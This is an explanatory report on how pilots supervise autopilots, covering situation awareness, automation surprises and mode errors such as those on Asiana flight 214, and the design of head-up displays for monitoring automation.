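# Head-up and head-mounted displays for supervising automated systems

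## What it means to supervise automation

A head-up display is a transparent panel, fixed in front of a pilot or driver, that overlays information on the view outside. A head-mounted display does much the same from a helmet or a pair of glasses, and its image moves with the wearer's gaze. The Royal Navy's Buccaneer, a low-level bomber that first flew in 1958, carried one of the earliest head-up displays because its pilot had no time to look back and forth between the instruments and a bombsight. Airliners and cars now carry them too, but unlike the Buccaneer pilot, the people using them often spend long stretches watching a computer do the flying or driving.

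### The pilot and the autopilot

An airliner is cruising at 35,000 feet with the autopilot on when air traffic control clears it to descend to 24,000. The pilot turns a knob until a small window reads 24,000, then presses a button to choose how the aircraft will descend. The autopilot lowers the nose, the autothrottle (which controls engine thrust) reduces power, and some minutes later the aircraft levels off. The pilot watches throughout, ready to step in if the aircraft does something else.

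*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report by Sheridan and Hennessy for the US National Research Council, defines supervisory control as the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. For example, a pilot supervising an automated descent plans it, programs it, monitors it, diagnoses anything odd, intervenes if necessary and learns something for next time. Monitoring takes up most of the time.

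In the example, the knob set a target and the button set a mode. A mode is a setting that determines how the automation interprets commands and behaves, so the same target can produce quite different flying. In "vertical speed" mode, the aircraft descends at the rate the pilot has selected. In "flight level change" mode, it holds a chosen airspeed on the way to the selected altitude, and the rate of descent can vary. The automation state is the automation's current mode, its target and whether it is engaged.

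A supervisor needs all of that at once, as a landing approach described in HindSight (2014), a European air safety magazine, shows. The pilot wanted to descend faster and selected flight level change. The altitude set in the window was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. Researchers call this kind of event an automation surprise.

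The person's control over the machine also varies. A person *in the loop* approves each action before the machine carries it out, while a person *on the loop* watches the machine act and can stop it. A pilot is on the loop when an autopilot levels off at 24,000 feet by itself, as real autopilots do. The pilot would be in the loop if the autopilot proposed levelling off and waited for a button press. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) describes a general shift from being in the loop to being on the loop among pilots, drivers and firefighters.

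*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) defines ten finer levels of automation, according to whether the person, the computer or both perform each of four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. At the "decision support" level, both generate options, the person selects one and the computer implements it. At "supervisory control", the ninth level, the computer generates, selects and implements, and the person only shares in the monitoring. A NASA-funded project, *Situation Awareness and Levels of Automation*, sorted the autopilot modes of the MD-11 airliner into a taxonomy of levels. A pilot who has lost track of the mode may therefore also have lost track of how much of the work is still theirs.

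People in aviation also use "in the loop" for a state of mind. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, mentions an air traffic controller who keeps playing the traffic in her head after her shift ends. She has no authority over any aircraft but is still, in some respects, in the loop. The dangerous case is the reverse, when someone has full authority but does not know what is going on.

### Situation awareness and how to measure it

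That picture is usually called situation awareness. The usual account, from the engineer Mica Endsley in 1995, divides it into three levels: perceiving what matters, comprehending it, and projecting what will happen next.

Suppose the airliner must cross a waypoint at or below 24,000 feet. It is four minutes from the waypoint, passing 30,000 feet and descending at 1,000 feet a minute. A pilot who reads the altitude and descent rate off the instruments has the first level, perception. Comprehension is recognising that the aircraft is in vertical speed mode, holding a rate somebody set earlier, and that this rate is too slow to meet the restriction. Projection is predicting that the aircraft will cross the waypoint 2,000 feet too high. A pilot can manage the first level without the others, so a display that makes the numbers easier to read may not help the pilot notice the problem.

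*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, collects criticisms of the three-level scheme. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how pilots work with automation, called situation awareness "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Others object to placing perception before understanding, because people's expectations affect what they look for. That objection seems right, and it matters here because a pilot who believes the aircraft is descending will look for signs of a descent. Still, nearly everyone who measures situation awareness uses the three levels, including most critics when they need a numerical measure.

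One way to get a number is to stop the world and ask. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley devised, the experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, hides the displays, and puts questions that have right answers. The experiment by Smith and colleagues gives a good idea of the procedure. They had 31 people run a simplified set of cockpit tasks for 24 minutes and stopped them twelve times, after anything from a minute and a half to two and a half minutes. At each stop the screen went blank and the participant answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level. Is this fuel pump on? (Perception.) Is the level in that tank rising or falling? (Comprehension, since the answer depends on several pumps together.) Will the tank drop below its limit in the next 30 seconds? (Projection.)

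The alternative is to let people rate themselves afterwards. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) they rate the demand the situation made on their attention, the supply of attention they had to give, and their understanding of what was going on. The usual overall score is

understanding − (demand − supply).

A pilot with ratings of 15 for understanding, 20 for supply and 10 for demand scores 25. If more traffic raises demand to 16 and nothing else changes, the score drops to 19, although the pilot may know as much as before.

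That is one reason the two methods can disagree. Moens and colleagues report that most studies comparing freeze questions with self-ratings found no significant correlation. Self-ratings seem to reflect workload and confidence. They also reflect outcomes, since people who have just done well tend to conclude that they knew what was happening. This is a problem when studying automation, because a pilot who is sure the aircraft is in one mode when it is in another will answer the freeze question wrongly but rate their own awareness highly.

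A recent experiment shows why self-ratings of situation awareness are hard to interpret. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people watched for hazards around simulated self-driving vehicles and drones using screens, a vibrating vest, or both. Their scores on SART, a self-rating of situation awareness, were higher with the vest alone than with the screens alone. People may have known more about the hazards when using the vest, or the vibrations may just have felt unambiguous, and a self-rating can't distinguish between these explanations.

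SAGAT has the better record, with some qualifications. In the evidence Moens and colleagues gathered, it detected the difference researchers had predicted in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that applied it as intended. But those figures come from a meta-analysis by Endsley, SAGAT's inventor, which counted agreement with the researchers' expectations as success, and that is slightly circular. SAGAT also requires pausing the task, which is impossible in a real aircraft. Eye tracking works in flight, but it records where people look and gives little evidence of what they understand. Smith and colleagues tried to predict awareness from eye movements, brain activity, heart rate and other signals together. On a scale where 1 would be perfect prediction, they reached 0.36 for total awareness and 0.00 for comprehension.

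### Out of the loop

The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill that makes it hard to take over from automation. The classic statement of it is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), written mainly with chemical plants and similar systems in mind. Bainbridge starts by observing that designers automate whatever they can, often because they think human operators are unreliable, and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator monitors the machine and takes over when it fails.

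Automation makes both jobs harder. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may take over like a novice, overcorrecting and making the process swing around its target. Takeovers also happen when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual. An operator who has to take over in seconds also has no time to learn what the process is doing. Bainbridge points out that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

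Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A cockpit is busier than that, so the figure does not transfer directly to pilots. For a deeper reason, Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The computer got the job because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, so a person cannot adequately check its decisions in real time.

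She also saw that automation can hide a problem by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot corrected for a failing engine, so the crew did not notice the failure. When the correction stopped, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

Bainbridge saw limits to what a better display could do. Showing the target values beside the actual ones helps an operator to monitor. But operators will not watch a screen if the automation almost never fails, and if the computer can work out the right values to display, it could do the comparison itself and sound an alarm. She also wondered whether a display that people absorb without effort might teach them less about the process than a clumsier one, though she acknowledged that this was speculation.

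Bainbridge was arguing from plant experience and other people's studies. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the problem experimentally in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made navigation decisions for a car with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. There were five levels of automation: the person decided alone, the program only gave advice, the program's decisions needed the person's consent, its decisions went ahead unless the person vetoed them, or the program was fully automatic. The program then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

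People were slower to decide after the automation failed when their awareness had been low. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept, and they lost the most under full automation. They could still report the basic data, but they understood less well what the data meant for the task.

For display design, the cause of the loss matters more than its size. Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including that people stop paying attention, that they take in information passively instead of working with it, and that automation changes the feedback they get. They concluded that passivity was the most likely cause. Better information on a display should fix most of a feedback problem, but people who no longer make the decisions may not do the thinking needed to understand the situation, even if a display shows them every fact. The experiment used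 a route-planning task on the ground, which is very different from work in a cockpit, so it doesn't show how large the loss would be for a trained crew. Its conclusion about the cause is consistent with Bainbridge's, which she reached in a different way.

Returning to manual control is not much of a solution either. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students clear moving targets from a screen at each of their ten levels of automation, and the students missed the most targets when they worked entirely by hand. Automation helps in normal operation. The person monitoring it usually remains responsible, however, and *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) identifies this combination of monitoring and responsibility as especially problematic.

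### Down, up or on the head

An airliner's cockpit already shows the pilot what the autopilot is doing, mostly on head-down displays, the screens and instruments that a pilot must look down to read. While reading them, the pilot cannot watch the runway or other traffic, and the pilot's eyes must refocus after looking up. A head-up display puts some of the same information on glass in the forward view, focused at a great distance so that the symbols and the scenery are sharp together, but only someone facing the glass can see it. A head-mounted display keeps the information in sight wherever the wearer looks. The hope is that supervisors who never have to look away will notice sooner when the automation is in the wrong mode or following the wrong target, and so keep the real influence over the machine that the principle of meaningful human control requires. Bainbridge, and Endsley and Kiris,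 give reasons to doubt that having the information in view is enough. Whether moving it into the forward view keeps the supervisor aware of the automation is therefore an empirical question.

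## How automation surprises pilots

The flight mode annunciator (FMA) is a row of short text labels along the top of each airline pilot's main flight display. It shows which autopilot and autothrottle modes are active or armed. An armed mode engages by itself when some condition is met. Pilots still lose track of the mode, and whether moving the labels into their forward view would help depends on why they lose track.

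### From expectation to surprise

Suppose a pilot selects vertical speed mode and sets a climb of 3,000 feet a minute. The aircraft is heavy and cannot climb that steeply without losing airspeed. To keep the speed safe, the autopilot switches by itself to level change mode and stops holding the selected rate of climb. A label on the FMA changes, but the pilot is talking to air traffic control and misses it. A minute later the pilot sees that the aircraft is climbing at only 1,200 feet a minute and does not know why.

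An autopilot can surprise a pilot without malfunctioning. The pilot starts with a reasonable expectation, the mode changes, and the autopilot does what the new mode requires. The mode label is the earliest clue. A pilot who misses it can discover the mismatch only from the aircraft's behaviour, which may look normal for a long time. For example, an autopilot in the wrong mode may fly correctly in level cruise for an hour, until it should start the descent.

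The switch in this example is a real feature of the Boeing 737-300. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a collection of studies for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) gathered 28 reports from pilots about mode changes they had not commanded, and this one was the most common. They call a supervisor's ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do "mode awareness". Anticipation matters because pilots look at the FMA when they expect it to change, so a pilot who doesn't know that a change is possible has no reason to look.

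### Mode errors, uncommanded changes and hidden failures

A pilot makes a mode error by doing something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes the captain of a Boeing 757 whose first officer set a target of 6,100 feet and chose flight level change for the descent. The aircraft had to stay above 10,000 feet until it passed a point on the approach, but flight level change does not enforce such restrictions. The aircraft was at about 9,400 feet, still short of the point, when the captain told the first officer to pull up. The crew of an Airbus that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992 also believed they had selected a different vertical mode from the one in use.

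A mode can change without the pilot commanding it or making a mistake. In another report that Rosenkrans quotes, a Boeing 737 was turning onto a new heading when it hit the wake of the aircraft in front. The roll mode changed to one that did not follow the selected heading. Neither pilot noticed, and they were about 70 degrees off course when a controller corrected them. Pilots can also change a mode by accident. The first officer of a DC-9 knocked the autopilot from altitude hold into climb while cleaning its control panel with a wet wipe.

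Sometimes a pilot's command changes the mode as a side effect. Sarter and Woods describe how this contributed to an airliner crash at Bangalore in 1990. If the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target altitude, selecting a lower altitude switched it to "open descent" mode. In that mode, the engines go to idle and the autopilot maintains airspeed by descending. The pilot probably did not know that the aircraft was already that close to its target altitude. Ten seconds before impact, the crew worked out what had happened, but with the engines at idle it was too late to recover.

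A hidden failure is a fault in equipment or a signal that the automation depends on. Evans, Young and colleagues, in *Analysis of Pilot Feedback Regarding the Use of State Awareness Technologies*, included several hidden failures in a NASA simulator study. In one, the instrument that measures height above the ground read minus 8 feet when the aircraft was at about 2,000 feet. The autothrottle went into its landing mode and pulled the thrust back to idle, and it did so again if the pilot pushed the levers forward. The FMA label would be a useful clue here, since a landing mode makes no sense at 2,000 feet. In another scenario, the autothrottle disconnected without the usual sound, so the pilots had to notice that it had stopped controlling the thrust.

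### What pilots know about their modes

Sarter and Woods first sent a survey to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds of those agreed that the automation still surprised them. About 45% agreed that they did not understand all the modes and features of the flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route. Pilots who had problems to report were probably more likely to reply, so these percentages are a poor guide to pilots in general.

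One crew's aircraft reached the point where it should have begun descending, but it stayed level while its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. Air traffic control had earlier held the crew at a lower altitude than planned, and they had not updated the cruising altitude in the computer. When they started the descent themselves, the aircraft descended at 6,000 feet a minute as the computer tried to return it to the planned path.

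Sarter and Woods then designed a simulated flight around problems of this kind. Of the 20 pilots who flew it, 14 had experience on the 737-300 and six were about to finish training on it. Few had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle will push the thrust levers forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step, and one of the other four included it only because they believed it was standard procedure. Only five pilots could name both of the main labels the FMA shows during the takeoff run.

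Near the end of the flight, the experimenters switched off the glideslope, a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indication and the steering bars disappeared from the display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it. Nobody timed them exactly, but the result suggests that removing a symbol from a screen is a poor way to warn someone, and the same would apply to a head-up display.

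In many of these tests, pilots answered questions, and people don't always do what they say they would. Some pilots argued afterwards that they would have held the thrust levers back by hand, which might have worked. Still, the gaps in their knowledge seem to have been real, and some pilots had been unaware of them, including one who said, "I never knew that I did not know this."

### Looking at the label and understanding it

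In the study by Evans and colleagues, 22 airline pilots ranked the FMA first among the indications they relied on to know what the autopilot was doing. Experiments suggest that pilots miss much of what it shows. Boeing displays briefly draw a green box around a mode label after it changes, but in Boeing research cited by Rosenkrans, pilots missed 30–40% of these changes. Rosenkrans also cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers made the vertical mode change without a command while the labels worked normally. Eleven of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path.

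Such numbers don't show whether the pilots failed to look or looked and failed to understand. Randall Mumaw of Boeing, with Nadine Sarter, Christopher Wickens and others, designed a study to distinguish the two, described in *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000). Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while the researchers recorded where they looked. Three times during the flight, the researchers put a false label on the FMA to see whether the pilot would notice. Afterwards they tested what each pilot knew about the modes.

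The pilots looked at basic instruments such as airspeed far more than at the mode labels. Even those who looked at a label did not always act on it, as Mumaw and Billman (2023) explain in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*. During the cruise, the researchers put the aircraft into a mode labelled VNAV ALT, which holds the present altitude. An aircraft in this mode will not start down at the planned point; for that it needs VNAV PTH, which follows the programmed path. Four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the VNAV ALT label and done nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend said they were surprised.

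A head-up display might have helped the seven pilots who apparently never looked at the label, by moving it into their forward view, but it might not have helped the nine who had already looked at it. Those nine may have been thinking about something else and failed to take the label in, as people often do, especially with things they don't expect. Or they may have read it correctly without knowing what it meant for the descent. With only 20 pilots and a deliberately awkward scenario, the exact split between the groups means little, but neither group is negligible.

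### Asiana flight 214

Asiana Airlines flight 214 was the flight described earlier, in which the aircraft climbed during its landing approach when the pilot wanted to descend. On 6 July 2013 the Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 291 passengers died. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) follows the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash closely enough to reconstruct the modes one by one.

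The weather was clear, but the airport's glideslope was out of service. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777. The instructor beside him was on his first flight in that role, and a third pilot watched from behind.

About 15 nautical miles from the runway, the autopilot was in flight level change mode and the autothrottle was in HOLD. In these modes the thrust levers stay where they are, and the autopilot controls airspeed by raising or lowering the nose. Air traffic control asked the crew to slow from 210 knots to 180. The pilot set the new speed and the autopilot raised the nose to reach it, which cut the rate of descent to 300 feet a minute. The aircraft began to drift above the proper path to the runway.

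At 4,300 feet the pilot switched the autopilot to vertical speed mode, with a descent of 1,000 feet a minute, and the autothrottle to speed mode, in which it adjusts thrust to hold the selected airspeed. But the descent was still too shallow. Just over five miles from the runway the aircraft was 450 feet too high, at 2,250 feet. The pilot set 3,000 feet in the altitude window, the height the aircraft would climb to if the pilot had to abandon the landing.

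He then made the mode error of selecting flight level change again, believing it would bring the aircraft down faster. Because the selected altitude was now above the aircraft, the autopilot started a climb and the autothrottle added power. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the pilot did not call out the change, and the instructor, who was probably busy with the flaps, did not notice it.

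The pilot noticed the climb, disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers to idle and pushed the nose down. Moving the levers put the autothrottle back into HOLD. Ten miles earlier HOLD had been harmless, because the autopilot was controlling the airspeed by raising and lowering the nose. With the autopilot off, no part of the automation was controlling the airspeed, but the pilot thought the autothrottle was. None of the three people in the cockpit noticed that the autothrottle's mode had changed.

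At 500 feet the airspeed was 137 knots, as planned, and the aircraft was only slightly above the correct path, so a glance at either value would have been reassuring. But the engines were at idle, the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of the required 700 or so, and the speed was still falling. Soon the lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was too low, and the pilot pulled the nose up, which slowed the aircraft further. By the time the instructor pushed the thrust levers forward, at 114 knots, the aircraft was too slow and too low to climb away.

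The autothrottle's behavior also depended on the two flight directors, which display steering guidance, and this made the automation harder to understand. The crew turned both off, but not at the same moment. If both had been off together, the autothrottle would have returned to speed mode and held 137 knots. Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this, according to *Operational Factors*, an NTSB presentation on the investigation.

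The pilot later told investigators that he thought the autothrottle was "always working". Interviews with other Asiana pilots and instructors revealed similar misunderstandings. A more prominent HOLD label might therefore not have saved the flight, because he would have had to both notice it and know that HOLD made him responsible for the airspeed. The NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of the airspeed, and listed fatigue and the complexity of the automation among the contributing factors. It called for simpler automation and better training. It also saw a need for a low-speed alert suited to landing, since the 777's existing one was meant for cruise.

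### How often it happens

In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three automation surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours.

A pilot who is surprised three times a year, with up to one in ten surprises leading to an undesired state, gets into such a state at most about once every three years. An airline with 1,000 pilots could still receive 300 reports a year, although two pilots in the same cockpit might report the same event.

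These figures depend on pilots' memories. Pilots may have forgotten small surprises, which would make the true rate higher and the share of surprises that had consequences lower. When asked for their most recent surprise, they may also have described an earlier, more dramatic one. A survey of this kind also misses cases in which the pilot never found out that the mode was wrong, and the simulator studies suggest that pilots miss many mode changes.

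### Poor monitoring or normal sensemaking

Researchers disagree about what an automation surprise shows about the pilot. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attribute surprises to complacency. When automation works well flight after flight, people come to trust it too much and check it too little. On this account, a surprise is a lapse in one person's monitoring, which researchers could in principle measure against an ideal pattern of attention.

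Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field see automation surprise as a normal part of making sense of a complicated system. Pilots interpret what they see in light of what they already believe about the situation. They explain away or ignore small discrepancies until they realise that the evidence no longer fits and they have to think again. That moment is the surprise. Its main cause is a gap between how the automation works and what the crew know about it.

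In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) used the Dutch survey to compare these accounts. They reasoned that if excessive trust were the cause, a surprise should reduce it, but 59% of the 180 pilots who described a surprise reported no change in their trust. If complacent pilots had stopped checking, an alarm or a colleague should usually have caught the problem, but 89% had noticed it themselves. The pilots could name several causes, and in 63% of cases they named a system malfunction. Because aircraft systems rarely malfunction, De Boer and Dekker infer that the pilots had not understood the system. They conclude that the sensemaking account fits better.

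The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The survey asked pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and people who remember saying that will mostly have noticed the problem themselves. Reading "malfunction" as "misunderstanding" may well be right, but it assumes much of what the survey was supposed to test. De Boer and Dekker also report that excessive trust or complacency made up only 12% of the 315 causes pilots named, but pilots mentioned it in 38 of the 180 cases, or 21%, and people are not good at recognising their own complacency.

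The better evidence for the sensemaking account comes from the cockpit. Nine pilots looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing, so their error was not simply a failure to check. The Asiana captain had a false belief about the autothrottle that closer monitoring might not have corrected. But seven of the Boeing 747 pilots apparently never looked at the label, and three people missed the change to HOLD. Failures of sensemaking and of monitoring probably each explain part of the problem.

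They do lead to different displays. If the main problem is that pilots don't look, the designer should make mode changes harder to miss. Rosenkrans reports that US certification guidance already suggests boxing and flashing a label for about ten seconds when an armed mode engages, and sounding an alert in some situations. Putting the labels on a head-up display has the same purpose.

If the main problem is that pilots don't understand the modes, designers should show what the automation will do. Evans and colleagues tested a display with a green line showing where the autopilot would take the aircraft over the next five minutes, and circles where the mode would change. Pilots rated their own situation awareness higher with the line, although self-ratings are weak evidence. With VNAV ALT engaged, a line like this would run level past the point where the descent should begin, so a pilot could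 see the problem without knowing what the label meant. Boeing has also proposed cutting the modes from around 25 to seven, with labels such as CLIMB that describe what the aircraft will do.

Showing the predicted path would not have been enough on Asiana 214. The path would have turned upwards when the pilot selected flight level change, but he noticed that climb at once without it. The fatal misunderstanding came afterwards, when he was flying by hand and thought the autothrottle was controlling the speed. To correct it, a display would have had to make clear that he now had to control the speed himself.

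## How a head-up display shows the flight path and the automation

On a visual approach like Asiana 214's, the pilot looks through the windshield at the runway, while the airspeed and mode labels are on the panel below. A head-up display puts this information in the same line of sight as the runway. Unlike any panel instrument, it can also mark the actual spot on the ground that the aircraft is heading for.

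### From the image source to the eye

An image source, such as a cathode-ray tube or a liquid-crystal panel, produces the symbols as a small, bright picture. If a sheet of glass simply reflected that picture towards the pilot, the picture would appear about a metre away and would look blurred when the pilot focused on the runway.

A head-up display places its image source at the focal point of a lens or curved mirror, so the light from each point of the picture leaves as a parallel beam. Light from a distant mountain also reaches the eye in nearly parallel rays, so the eye focuses on the symbols as if they were just as far away. Engineers call this collimation. It also keeps each symbol over the same distant object when the pilot's head moves, whereas a dot of ink on the windshield would slide across the view.

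The light then reaches the combiner, a tilted transparent plate between the pilot and the windshield. It reflects the symbols towards the pilot and lets the outside view through. Most head-up displays project only one colour, usually green, and some combiners have a coating that reflects only that colour.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives its expectations for these displays in advisory circular AC 25-11B, *Electronic Flight Displays* (2014). This guidance describes one acceptable way for a manufacturer to show that the displays in a large aircraft meet the regulations, and it includes a long appendix on head-up displays. For instance, pilots should be able to read the symbols against backgrounds ranging from near darkness to sunlit cloud, a two-thousandfold range of brightness.

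The parallel beam has a limited width, so the pilot can see the symbols only when their eyes are within a space called the eyebox. The FAA's minimum is 3 inches wide, 2 inches high and 4 inches deep, centred on the pilot's normal eye position, and many eyeboxes are somewhat larger.

The eyebox, the space a pilot's eyes must be in to see the display, matters for someone who has to watch an autopilot for hours. In the 1990s Lockheed Martin asked the FAA to approve a pair of head-up displays as the primary flight displays of its L382J transport, the first attempt to use them that way. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority objected that a pilot leaning back during the cruise might be outside the eyebox and miss an upset. The FAA replied, in its *Special Conditions* (1997) for the aircraft, that the pilot flying should be sitting properly anyway. That is a reasonable rule, but pilots may not always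 follow it, and they can read a panel display from a relaxed position. A head-worn display avoids the problem by moving with the wearer, but the FAA's circular excludes such displays, and the current recommended practice on head-up displays from SAE, an engineering standards body, does not specifically cover them either.

### Symbols that line up with the world

Conformal symbology consists of symbols that line up with the real objects or directions they represent. A conformal horizon line lies along the real horizon. A mark 3 degrees below that line covers whatever is 3 degrees below the horizon outside, such as the touchdown zone of a runway. An airspeed readout is not conformal, because nothing outside corresponds to it.

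The alignment is never perfect. The FAA allows an error of 5 milliradians, or 0.29 degrees, at the centre of the display, and more towards the edges. Because an approach path is shallow, small angular errors move the marked spot a long way along the ground. On a 3-degree path, an error of 0.29 degrees moves it by more than 1,600 feet when the aircraft is 1,000 feet up, and by just over 300 feet when it is 200 feet up. A combiner that folds away can add a larger error if it does not lock fully into position, and the display is supposed to alert the pilot when that makes the symbols misleading.

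Conformal symbols also move faster than the panel symbols pilots are used to. In the NASA study *An Experimental Evaluation of Head-Up Display Formats*, Naish and Miller (1980) point out that the horizon on a typical panel instrument moves only a sixth as far as the real one when the nose rises or falls. A conformal horizon has to match the real one, so it moves six times as fast as the one on the panel.

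A head-up display covers only part of the windshield, so it can be too narrow to show the flight path. An aircraft landing in a crosswind points its nose partly into the wind, so it travels at an angle to where it is pointing. At 140 knots in a 35-knot crosswind, that angle is about 14 degrees. If the display doesn't extend that far to the side, the runway and the symbol for the aircraft's path fall outside it.

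Designers usually stop such a symbol at the edge of the display, where it is visible but no longer in the right place. A pilot who took it for a conformal symbol would misjudge where the aircraft was going. The FAA therefore asks for a symbol to look different when its movement is limited, for example with dashed lines instead of solid ones. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) goes further in its November 2025 position paper, *Head-Up Display (HUD) and Vision Systems*. It wants displays wide enough to show the drift in the strongest crosswind in which the aircraft may land.

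### The flight path vector

On a normal approach, an airliner's nose points slightly above the horizon while the aircraft descends. The flight path vector, usually a small circle with wings, shows where the aircraft is going rather than where its nose points. If the circle lies on the touchdown zone, the aircraft will reach the ground there unless its path changes. The FAA considers the symbol essential for most uses of a head-up display.

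Its height on the display depends on the flight path angle:

flight path angle = arctan(vertical speed ÷ ground speed)

Both speeds must be in the same units. A ground speed of 140 knots is about 14,180 feet a minute. The tangent of 3 degrees is 0.0524, so a 3-degree descent at that speed requires a vertical speed of 14,180 × 0.0524, or about 740 feet a minute.

If the aircraft keeps an airspeed of 140 knots but meets a 20-knot headwind, its ground speed falls to 120 knots. The same descent rate of 740 feet a minute then gives a path of 3.5 degrees, which ends short of the runway. The correct rate is about 640 feet a minute. A pilot using panel instruments has to work this out or notice that the aircraft is getting low. On a head-up display, the pilot sees the vector move below the touchdown zone.

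The Asiana approach shows how a flight path vector can help. At 500 feet, the aircraft was flying at 137 knots and descending at 1,200 feet a minute. If its ground speed was about the same as its airspeed, it was descending at an angle of 4.9 degrees. Its airspeed and height both looked nearly normal, but the vector would have appeared over the water, well short of the runway.

Designers can instead calculate the path relative to the air, by subtracting the angle at which the wing meets the air from the angle of the nose. The FAA accepts this method, which ignores wind. Naish and Miller rejected it because it could show the aircraft climbing in a downdraft, when the aircraft may be getting closer to the ground.

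When a pilot raises the nose, the aircraft takes a moment to change direction, so an exact flight path vector lags behind the controls and is awkward to steer by. Naish and Miller added a signal from the nose's movement, which faded with a time constant of 1.6 seconds. This makes the symbol easier to fly, but for a second or two it is partly a prediction. A pilot who is only watching the autopilot benefits less from this change.

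### Four kinds of information

A pilot supervising an autopilot needs to know what the aircraft is doing, what the automation is steering towards, which mode it is in, and whether the information can be trusted. A head-up display shows all four as green marks on the same piece of glass, so they are easy to confuse.

The flight path vector, airspeed, altitude and energy cue show what the aircraft is doing, and they mean the same thing whether a person or an autopilot is flying. The energy cue is a small mark beside the vector. It is above the vector's wing when the aircraft is speeding up and below it when the aircraft is slowing down.

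The guidance cue shows what the automation is steering towards. It is typically a small circle or dot, and the aircraft is following the guidance when the cue sits inside the flight path vector. A computer calculates the cue by combining several measurements, such as the distance from the desired path and the angle of the nose, into one instruction. The display also shows the targets the pilot has selected, such as a speed or an altitude.

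Naish and Miller compared display formats built around a guidance cue with ones built around a flight path vector. Fourteen commercially licensed pilots flew simulated approaches through changing winds. When they flew on instruments alone, they followed the path about equally well with both, though a conventional guidance cue had a slight advantage in poor conditions. When they could also use the outside view, they did better with the vector. They also moved the control column less with the vector, which the experimenters took as a sign of lower workload. The pilots still preferred the guidance cue, which they were used to. The cue's calculations were not very good, so the results may understate what a guidance cue can do.

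Those pilots were flying by hand, but a guidance cue has a further weakness when an autopilot is flying. If the same computer calculates the cue and steers the aircraft, the cue will stay centred even when the aircraft is following the wrong path. For this reason, the FAA says that a head-up display used to monitor an autopilot should show how far the aircraft is from its path, based on raw data from sources the autopilot does not use. It should also show the autopilot's mode, whether the autopilot is engaged, and a visual warning if it disconnects.

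The mode labels on a head-up display repeat those on the flight mode annunciator (FMA), including any changes of state. On some Boeing aircraft, for example, a change from LAND 3 to LAND 2 during an automatic landing means the system has lost some of its redundancy, even though the aircraft's path may not change.

Failure flags and alerts show whether the rest of the display can be trusted. An X might cover a value that has failed, or a message might appear because two sensors disagree. But a flag can appear only if the equipment detects the fault. A plausible but wrong display, unlike a blank one, gives the pilot no reason to look down at the instrument panel. In November 2026 the FAA proposed a directive about erroneous head-up display indications on 734 US-registered Bombardier business jets (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Targets Head-Up Display Flaw in Bombardier Jets*). The FAA believes the problem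 could lead to spatial disorientation, loss of control and flight into terrain (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Proposes AD Affecting 734 U.S.-Registered Bombardier Jets*).

### Watching an automatic landing

Suppose an airliner on autopilot is 1,000 feet above the runway and descending at 740 feet a minute, about 80 seconds from touchdown. The autopilot is following the glideslope and a second radio beam that gives the direction of the runway. At about 50 feet, it should begin the flare, raising the nose to soften the landing.

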